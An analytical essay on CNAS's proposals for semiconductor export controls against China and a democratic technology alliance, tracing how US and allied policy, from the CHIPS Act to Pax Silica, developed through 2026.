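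Satellites are the paper's main example. American firms had about 75 percent of the world satellite market before Washington tightened its export rules in 1998, and less than half by 2012. In a Commerce Department survey, 35 percent of nearly 1,000 respondents said they had lost sales because of the rules between 2009 and 2012. The timing is consistent with harm from the controls, but the paper says only that they "likely" harmed the industry. European firms might have gained market share anyway, and respondents who disliked the rules may have overstated their effect on sales.

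The chip proposal more closely resembles earlier American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal policy for Congress, found those limits ineffective. European and Japanese companies had kept selling China tools less than two generations behind the best available commercially.

Most of these warnings apply to unilateral controls. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refuse to sell a machine, no foreign competitor can take the order, and ASML gains little by removing American parts. The warning about indigenisation is the exception. Multilateral controls should make China try harder to build its own machines, because it would have no other supplier to turn to.

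*Rethinking Export Controls* accepts that risk because it expects China's effort to fall short, given its limited progress after decades of trying to make its own chips and jet engines. The paper's three tenets follow from this view. The United States should usually act with allies. It should use controls mainly to hinder a country's efforts to produce a technology itself, and only where that country has no other viable source. And controls should serve a national technology strategy, backed by research spending, rather than be used to win concessions. Allied controls on EUV machines clearly meet these criteria. New controls on etching tools would be harder to justify now that Chinese firms make good ones.

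*Rethinking Export Controls* fits less well with CNAS's earlier advice on chips. *The American AI Century* recommended chip restrictions aimed at a few named companies, but the later paper calls controls on single companies difficult and costly to enforce.

CNAS also invited outside experts to write about export controls in August 2020, and some of them disagreed with Rasser. William Reinsch, of the think tank CSIS, was more pessimistic in *Trade Controls are a Limited Tool of Foreign Policy* (2020). He argued that keeping rivals a generation or two behind had worked while they could not develop their own alternatives, but that China now could. Controls might still make China take ten years instead of five and pay ten times what it had budgeted, but that would help only if the United States used the time to advance. The trade lawyer Amanda DeBusk was more favourable to controls in *As Warfighting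 Becomes High-Tech, Export Controls are the Front Line* (2020). She accepted that technology eventually leaks, but thought that a lead of several years was worth a great deal to the military and that Washington sometimes had to act alone.

Another contribution, listed in CNAS's *Export Controls Are a Defining Instrument of U.S. National Security*, objected to using controls for purely economic aims. That objection is a problem for Rasser's approach, which was meant to preserve both a military and a competitive edge in technology. Dutch and Japanese companies compete for the same competitive edge, so their governments have less reason to help protect it than to keep weapons technology from a common adversary.

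### Factories at home and with allies

Export controls on China would not reduce America's dependence on fabs in Taiwan, which CNAS described as a potential flashpoint for conflict. Because a new fab cost $10 billion to $20 billion, CNAS proposed paying existing American fabs to replace their machines, which some had to do every two or three years to stay competitive. But few fabs were suitable. Intel was the only American company still trying to make the most advanced processors after GlobalFoundries gave up in 2018.

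The Pentagon needs chips that nobody has tampered with, but buys too few to keep an advanced fab in business. Its Trusted Foundry programme had relied on IBM for most of its advanced custom chips. When GlobalFoundries, which belongs to the United Arab Emirates, bought IBM's plants, the plants lost their trusted status. The Pentagon had no alternative, so it signed a seven-year contract with GlobalFoundries anyway. CNAS suggested partnerships with American companies to design, make, package and test secure chips, but did not specify the terms.

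Its most ambitious idea was an international fab consortium, in which allies would share the cost of new foundries. CNAS wanted the members to include the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, the leaders in chipmaking equipment. But Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were the best at running advanced foundries, so the consortium would have needed at least one of them. Members would also have had to agree on where to build, and taxpayers might reasonably have objected to paying for a factory in another country.

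Congress chose national subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided about $52 billion, including $39 billion to build and modernise fabs, and added a 25 percent tax credit. TSMC and Samsung won large awards for factories in the United States, which brought in the expertise that CNAS's three countries lacked. Intel won up to $3 billion to make secure chips for the Pentagon, much as CNAS had suggested. Japan and the European Union subsidised their own fabs, and no joint consortium seems to have followed.

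### The October 2022 rules and the allies

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* notes that the department acted unilaterally. Washington departed from CNAS's advice by moving before its allies and by restricting chips for a whole country. The second departure was only partial, because the rules covered the most advanced processors and left unrestricted most of the commodity chips that Rasser had wanted to keep selling.

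The government's aim had also changed. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States would no longer try to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" and would seek as large a lead as possible. Selling chips to keep China dependent makes less sense if the goal is to limit its computing power now. Restricting chips also affects AI companies long before a ban on chipmaking machines reduces what fabs can make. A CNAS commentary (2023) agreed that the power to deny China advanced chips was valuable and becoming more so, but warned that key elements of the policy would probably backfire.

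In July 2023 Japan put controls on 23 types of equipment, according to The Next Web, and the Dutch government limited exports of some DUV machines the same year. This is good evidence for CNAS's premise that the allies would join, although they did so only after Washington had acted alone. Their controls were also less strict than the American ones. The main American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are barred from servicing advanced machines in Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to.

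The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing international forum whose members agree on lists of dual-use goods to control, did little to help close such gaps. It works by consensus, and CNAS (2025) points out that Russia, a member, has begun blocking proposals.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

According to ChinaTalk, Washington has made no substantive change to its equipment controls since December 2024. Congress has tried to take over with the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026. The bill would write the existing equipment controls, including the ban on servicing, into law and give allies 150 days to match them. If they did not, Commerce would apply American rules to their companies under the foreign direct product rule, through which the US claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

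The Dutch government called such measures "unacceptable between partners". In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten described the bill as "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute. Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

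In a discouraging precedent from 1982, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act would cause less trouble, because Washington has negotiated over chip tools for years and the allies stand to lose sales, not energy supplies. That is plausible, but it also means that years of negotiation had not produced the full alignment CNAS was counting on.

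In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the export limits, and then allowed them again. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. A year later Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict advanced chip sales more tightly, which supporters hoped to attach to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Asking for a share of the revenue treats controls as something to trade, which *Rethinking Export Controls* had advised against.

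CNAS's proposals on machines and chips did not address remote access. A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any, and Commerce did not count cloud services as exports. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that in January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to bring remote access under the export control law. In November Commerce issued its own rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, and linked data centres count together. Because officials feared diversion to China, the rule also requires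 licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Chinese fabs were making advanced chips in 2026, although early coverage had treated the export controls as close to decisive. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares the controls with the West's Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc, collects press reports that the newer controls had "hobbled" China's chip industry and left Huawei "crippled".

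The best evidence that the controls have slowed China is in lithography. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, and Chinese firms have no adequate substitute even for its DUV machines. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the imported tools in China's most advanced fabs would all stop working within a year without foreign servicing. ChinaTalk doubts this, because the engineers who service them are mostly Chinese and would stay, but it agrees that losing the ASML machines could stop advanced chipmaking for some years. The demand for remote access is also evidence, because Chinese companies would have less reason to rent American chips abroad if they could get enough good ones at home.

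Beijing now requires chipmakers to buy half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, which The Next Web says threatens $18 billion a year in American sales. The rule also weakens the argument that sales to China should continue because they fund research, since American toolmakers may lose much of that market whatever Washington does. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that tighter limits would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but China's progress in etching and deposition partly supports his claim. American companies are strong in both fields and face the strictest rules, so Chinese fabs had good reason to switch to local suppliers.

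It is uncertain how much of this progress the controls caused. China announced Made in China 2025, its plan to replace foreign technology, years before the October 2022 rules, and etching may be easier to master than lithography. The controls have probably delayed China's most advanced chips while enlarging the market for Chinese toolmakers. If those toolmakers learn to build good lithography machines, the allies will lose the chokepoint that CNAS's argument now mainly depends on.

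## An alliance of democracies for technology policy

Many of the programme's plans for competing with China, including controls on chipmaking machines, require several governments to act together. In October 2020, the programme's *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020) proposed a technology alliance, a standing group in which technology-leading democracies could agree on joint policies. It would cover issues from supply chains to facial recognition.

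CNAS worked on the proposal with two other think tanks, Japan's Asia Pacific Initiative and Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, paid for the project, which ran from March to June 2020. CNAS put a discussion draft on Google Docs for comment, and the partners held three online workshops, timed for Washington, Tokyo and Berlin. Nearly 200 people took part in some way.

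The partners also sent a survey to 643 experts, 407 of them in North America. Sixty-six replied, including 40 from the United States and 10 from Germany. Nobody from Canada, France or South Korea replied, though *Common Code* names all three as founding members. Of the 52 people who answered the question about need, 37 thought a new group was urgently needed and 13 thought it would help but was not a priority. Nobody said existing channels were enough. The survey is weak evidence of what governments would accept, because few experts replied and those who liked the idea were probably more likely to do so.

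The survey is more useful as a guide to priorities. Of the 52 respondents, 49 rated supply chain security as being of high or very high importance, compared with 38 for export controls and 35 for a jointly funded chip factory.

### Members and rules

The alliance would have ten voting members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union would be a core member without a vote. Founding members would need large economies, broad capabilities in important technologies, and a commitment to liberal democracy, the rule of law and human rights. They would also need a long-standing interest in international cooperation and important defence and intelligence ties with one another.

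The alliance would have no treaty. A small secretariat would organise meetings, and temporary working groups of officials, company experts and academics would do the detailed work. Each member would have one vote, and decisions would require consensus. Leaders and ministers would meet once a year, senior officials every quarter, and mid-level officials and working groups as needed. At the launch event, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020), Rasser estimated that an American president could go from the first phone calls to a founding summit in about a year.

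Rasser thought a group could have at most ten to twelve countries and still make decisions quickly. The OECD was too big, and the G7 lacked Australia, South Korea and the Netherlands.

Taiwan is the hardest case for the membership criteria. It is a democracy, it dominates contract chipmaking, and in 2020 its economy was about three-quarters the size of the Dutch one. Rasser and his co-authors do not explain why they left it out. They discuss Taiwan mainly as a weak point, exposed to Chinese espionage, sabotage or blockade. The alliance would help it screen investment and stop China from luring away its engineers, while members built new chip factories elsewhere. The reason for leaving Taiwan out was probably diplomatic, since none of the ten governments recognises it as a state and inviting its president to an annual summit would have caused a crisis with Beijing. But Taiwan would then have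 no vote in the alliance's plans to reduce the world's reliance on its most important industry.

In *Common Code*, Rasser and colleagues leave India out of the founding group because it had a tradition of non-alignment and because informal talks with Indian officials in March 2020 suggested that it would not want to be a founder. They treat India as the logical candidate for later expansion, which would need the founders' unanimous agreement. By October, Rasser thought that India might want to join from the start, because it had moved closer to the Quad, its security grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia.

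Finland and Sweden would be partners only on telecommunications, because they lacked the economic weight and breadth of the core members. Yet they are home to Nokia and Ericsson, the main Western alternatives to Huawei.

Rasser argued for admitting only democracies because supply chains should run through countries whose governments respect the rule of law and won't arbitrarily cut off their customers. A dispute between two of the proposed founders shows that democracies don't always meet this standard. In July 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on chipmaking chemicals that South Korean factories depended on. Democracies may be safer suppliers on average, but *Common Code* includes no procedure for settling such disputes.

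### What the alliance would do first

*Common Code* sets five early priorities:

- Make supply chains more secure and diverse, partly through a shared chip factory consortium.
- Protect critical technologies by aligning export controls on chipmaking equipment and sharing information about Chinese efforts to acquire technology.
- Fund secure digital infrastructure, especially in developing countries.
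- Counter unfair practices in the bodies that set technical standards.
- Agree norms for the use of technology, beginning with surveillance.

Joint research, technology forecasting, data flows and disinformation would come later, along with easier movement for scientists.

The infrastructure proposals were meant to offer poorer countries an alternative to Chinese networks and loans. Members would agree on priorities and direct their existing agencies, such as the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, towards them rather than create a joint bank. To attract private investors, they would build on the Blue Dot Network, a scheme in which the United States, Japan and Australia certify that projects are transparent and financially sound. They would also promote open interfaces in 5G networks, which let an operator combine equipment from different makers instead of depending on a single supplier.

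Price is the main difficulty. Jain and Kroenig (2022) argue in *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* that many governments chose Huawei largely because Chinese subsidies made it cheaper. A certificate does not close that price gap, and open interfaces would close it only if they brought in enough competitors. The alliance would have needed a lot of public money, and *Common Code* does not estimate how much.

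The standards proposal addresses a similar advantage. Technical standards determine whose patented inventions every manufacturer must use. According to *Common Code*, Beijing pays companies to attend standards meetings, encourages them to submit as many proposals as possible and often tells them which candidate to support. Huawei holds a much larger share of the essential patents for 5G than it did for 4G. The alliance would help its companies send full delegations and would press for rules against bloc voting, so that technical merit decided the outcome. But ten governments that fund delegations and coordinate their positions could easily become a bloc too. The proposal is stronger where values are at stake, as with the facial recognition standards that Chinese companies were promoting at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

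The project's participants also wanted work on norms to start with facial recognition. Members would decide how it fits into existing law, what due process people should have, and which uses to allow or forbid. They could then use sanctions and export controls against those who broke the norms. *Common Code* leaves all these decisions to the members, so it does not settle, for example, whether police may scan crowds in public.

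### A 5G ban under the alliance's rules

In July 2020 Britain decided to stop buying Huawei equipment for its 5G networks and to remove what it had by 2027. Australia had already shut the company out. Germany was undecided, and Beijing had threatened its car industry. South Korea left the choice to its operators, one of which used Huawei equipment. Suppose that Britain had asked the alliance for a common ban:

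1. A working group of officials, security agencies and network operators would assess the risk. Members could share intelligence at this stage without agreeing on a ban.
2. Senior officials would discuss the proposal at a quarterly meeting. Rasser and his co-authors expected common regulation to require unanimity, so Germany alone could stop it.
3. The EU would attend without a vote. National security is a matter for its member states, so France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands would each decide for themselves.
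4. Finland and Sweden could take part only by invitation, although their companies would have to supply most of the replacement equipment.
5. Countries in favour might want to go ahead as a smaller group. *Common Code* allows for this, but only after the alliance has proved itself.
6. Even a unanimous ban would have no legal force without a treaty. Each government would still have to act under its own laws.

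The most likely result would have been a list of shared security criteria, and the Prague Proposals on 5G security had already provided one in 2019. Delay would also have favoured Huawei. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who gave the keynote at the launch, pointed out that the company kept investing in European networks and research while governments argued. The alliance might still have helped by sharing evidence and paying for alternatives. In the end, Canada announced a ban in 2022, and in 2024 Germany agreed with its operators to remove Chinese parts from their core networks by the end of 2026.

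### Rival proposals

*Common Code* was one of several competing proposals. In May 2020 the British government was considering a "Democracy 10". That autumn Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, and Jared Cohen, then at Google, proposed a group of twelve "techno-democracies" in Foreign Affairs. CNAS's *Unite technodemocracies* (2021) lists the group's members. Schaake and Barker (2020), in *Democratic Source Code for a New U.S.-EU Tech Alliance*, wanted the United States to work mainly with the European Union.

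| Proposal | Members, compared with the ten in *Common Code* | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy 10 | Adds India, omits the Netherlands | Alternatives to Chinese 5G suppliers |
| Techno-democracies (T-12) | Adds Finland, India, Israel and Sweden; omits Italy and the Netherlands | Harmonised technology policy |
| US-EU pact | The United States and the whole EU, with other democracies in wider forums | Data, online platforms, competition and tax |

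The alliance proposed in *Common Code* would have included the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, while Democracy 10 and the T-12 would not. That was the most important difference in membership for chips, and it made the *Common Code* alliance much better suited to controlling chipmaking equipment. The T-12 was better suited to 5G.

Schaake disagreed about the EU. She feared that recruiting some of its members individually would weaken the rest, and thought that a small group might agree quickly but lack the scale to influence the world. Rasser replied that the EU had no vote so that the alliance could stay nimble. His answer works for intelligence sharing or joint research, but less well for trade and data protection. EU law binds all member states in those areas, so the four EU countries among the ten voting members could not deliver what they had voted for.

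### Objections

Many Europeans did not want to join a bloc against China. One survey respondent completely disagreed with what they took to be the project's purpose, technological decoupling from China, and called it "against European interests". Rasser and his co-authors answer that they oppose full decoupling and that the alliance's main purpose is to make its members more competitive. Rasser made the same point in Axios' *How democracies can push back on China's growing tech dominance*, saying that democracies should outcompete their rivals instead of spending so much energy on blocking them. The aim seems sincere, but the priorities include export controls aimed at China and a shared database of Chinese attempts to acquire technology, which a German minister would have had trouble presenting as neutral.

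The democracies also disagreed among themselves. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main agreement for transferring personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Washington had also threatened tariffs over France's tax on digital companies and, as Schaake and Barker note, had left OECD talks on the subject. Their proposed council would have dealt with both data rules and digital taxes. *Common Code* postpones data flows to the later agenda and leaves out digital taxes. It made sense to begin where members already agreed, but the argument over data would have come up anyway, because the court's ruling was about surveillance, which was on the early agenda.

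Rasser and his co-authors chose consensus because they feared that members would otherwise go back to acting separately. Only 15 of the 48 survey respondents preferred consensus with a right to abstain, while 20 wanted some form of majority vote. One respondent warned that members would probably never agree by consensus to anything binding, such as a restriction on a technology. Consensus is still easier to reach among ten allies than in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia must also agree. But requiring it effectively gives each member a veto in the hardest cases, such as a ban that would cost one member far more than the others.

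Democracies misuse surveillance too. *Common Code* acknowledges that their companies too often contribute to digital authoritarianism, and it asks members to set an example at home. But it provides no way to investigate or suspend a member that falls short. Because decisions would be made by consensus, a government with an intrusive surveillance programme could also block a norm against it.

### What governments built

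CNAS's later work dealt with smaller groups through which governments were already working. According to CNAS, Rasser argued in *Networked* that Australia was well placed to lead the Quad on technology policy. *Lighting the Path*, which CNAS published in August 2022, covered cooperation between the United States and Europe. Its seven authors included Rasser and Lamberth.

The EU and the United States created their Trade and Technology Council in June 2021. It closely resembled the body that Schaake and Barker had proposed, including in its name. Its ten working groups covered much of the agenda in *Common Code*, including standards, supply chains, export controls and the misuse of technology. The council gave the EU the full role that *Common Code* had denied it, but had no Asian members. It held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024 and appears to have been inactive since Trump returned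 to office.

The Quad set up a working group on critical and emerging technology in March 2021. It published principles for the design and use of technology and supported an open 5G network in Palau, much as *Common Code* had recommended for developing countries. It was an informal group of democracies, but only three of its four members were on the list of ten. The Quad's foreign ministers kept technology among their four priorities in July 2025, though the leaders' summit planned for India that year did not take place. All four countries have since joined Pax Silica, which deals with some of the same issues.

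Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that Taiwan, Canada and the EU began as guests. India joined in February (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026), and the EU signed in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

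A smaller group went further in November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists its ten signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Its structure resembles the one in *Common Code*, with a small core, a wider circle of partners and five working groups, including one on supply chains and another on technology security.

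Only five of the ten countries in *Common Code* signed, and Canada and the four EU members did not. The group does include Qatar and the UAE, monarchies that would fail the democratic test. Including them makes sense for an alliance about supply, because they can offer the money and energy that data centres need in large amounts. This group would find it much harder to agree on limits to surveillance.

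At the 2020 launch, Fontaine expected critics to say that a club of democracies would provoke autocracies. Pax Silica dropped the requirement that members be democracies but still drew that complaint. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle".

The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* asks whether the initiative will change where companies invest or be just another declaration. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also could not confirm that anyone had received an award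 for a related project, worth up to $50 million, to verify cargo in Panama.

Pax Silica has also not settled the question of chipmaking equipment, on which *Common Code* called for early agreement. The Netherlands did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, and its dispute with Washington over the MATCH Act continues.
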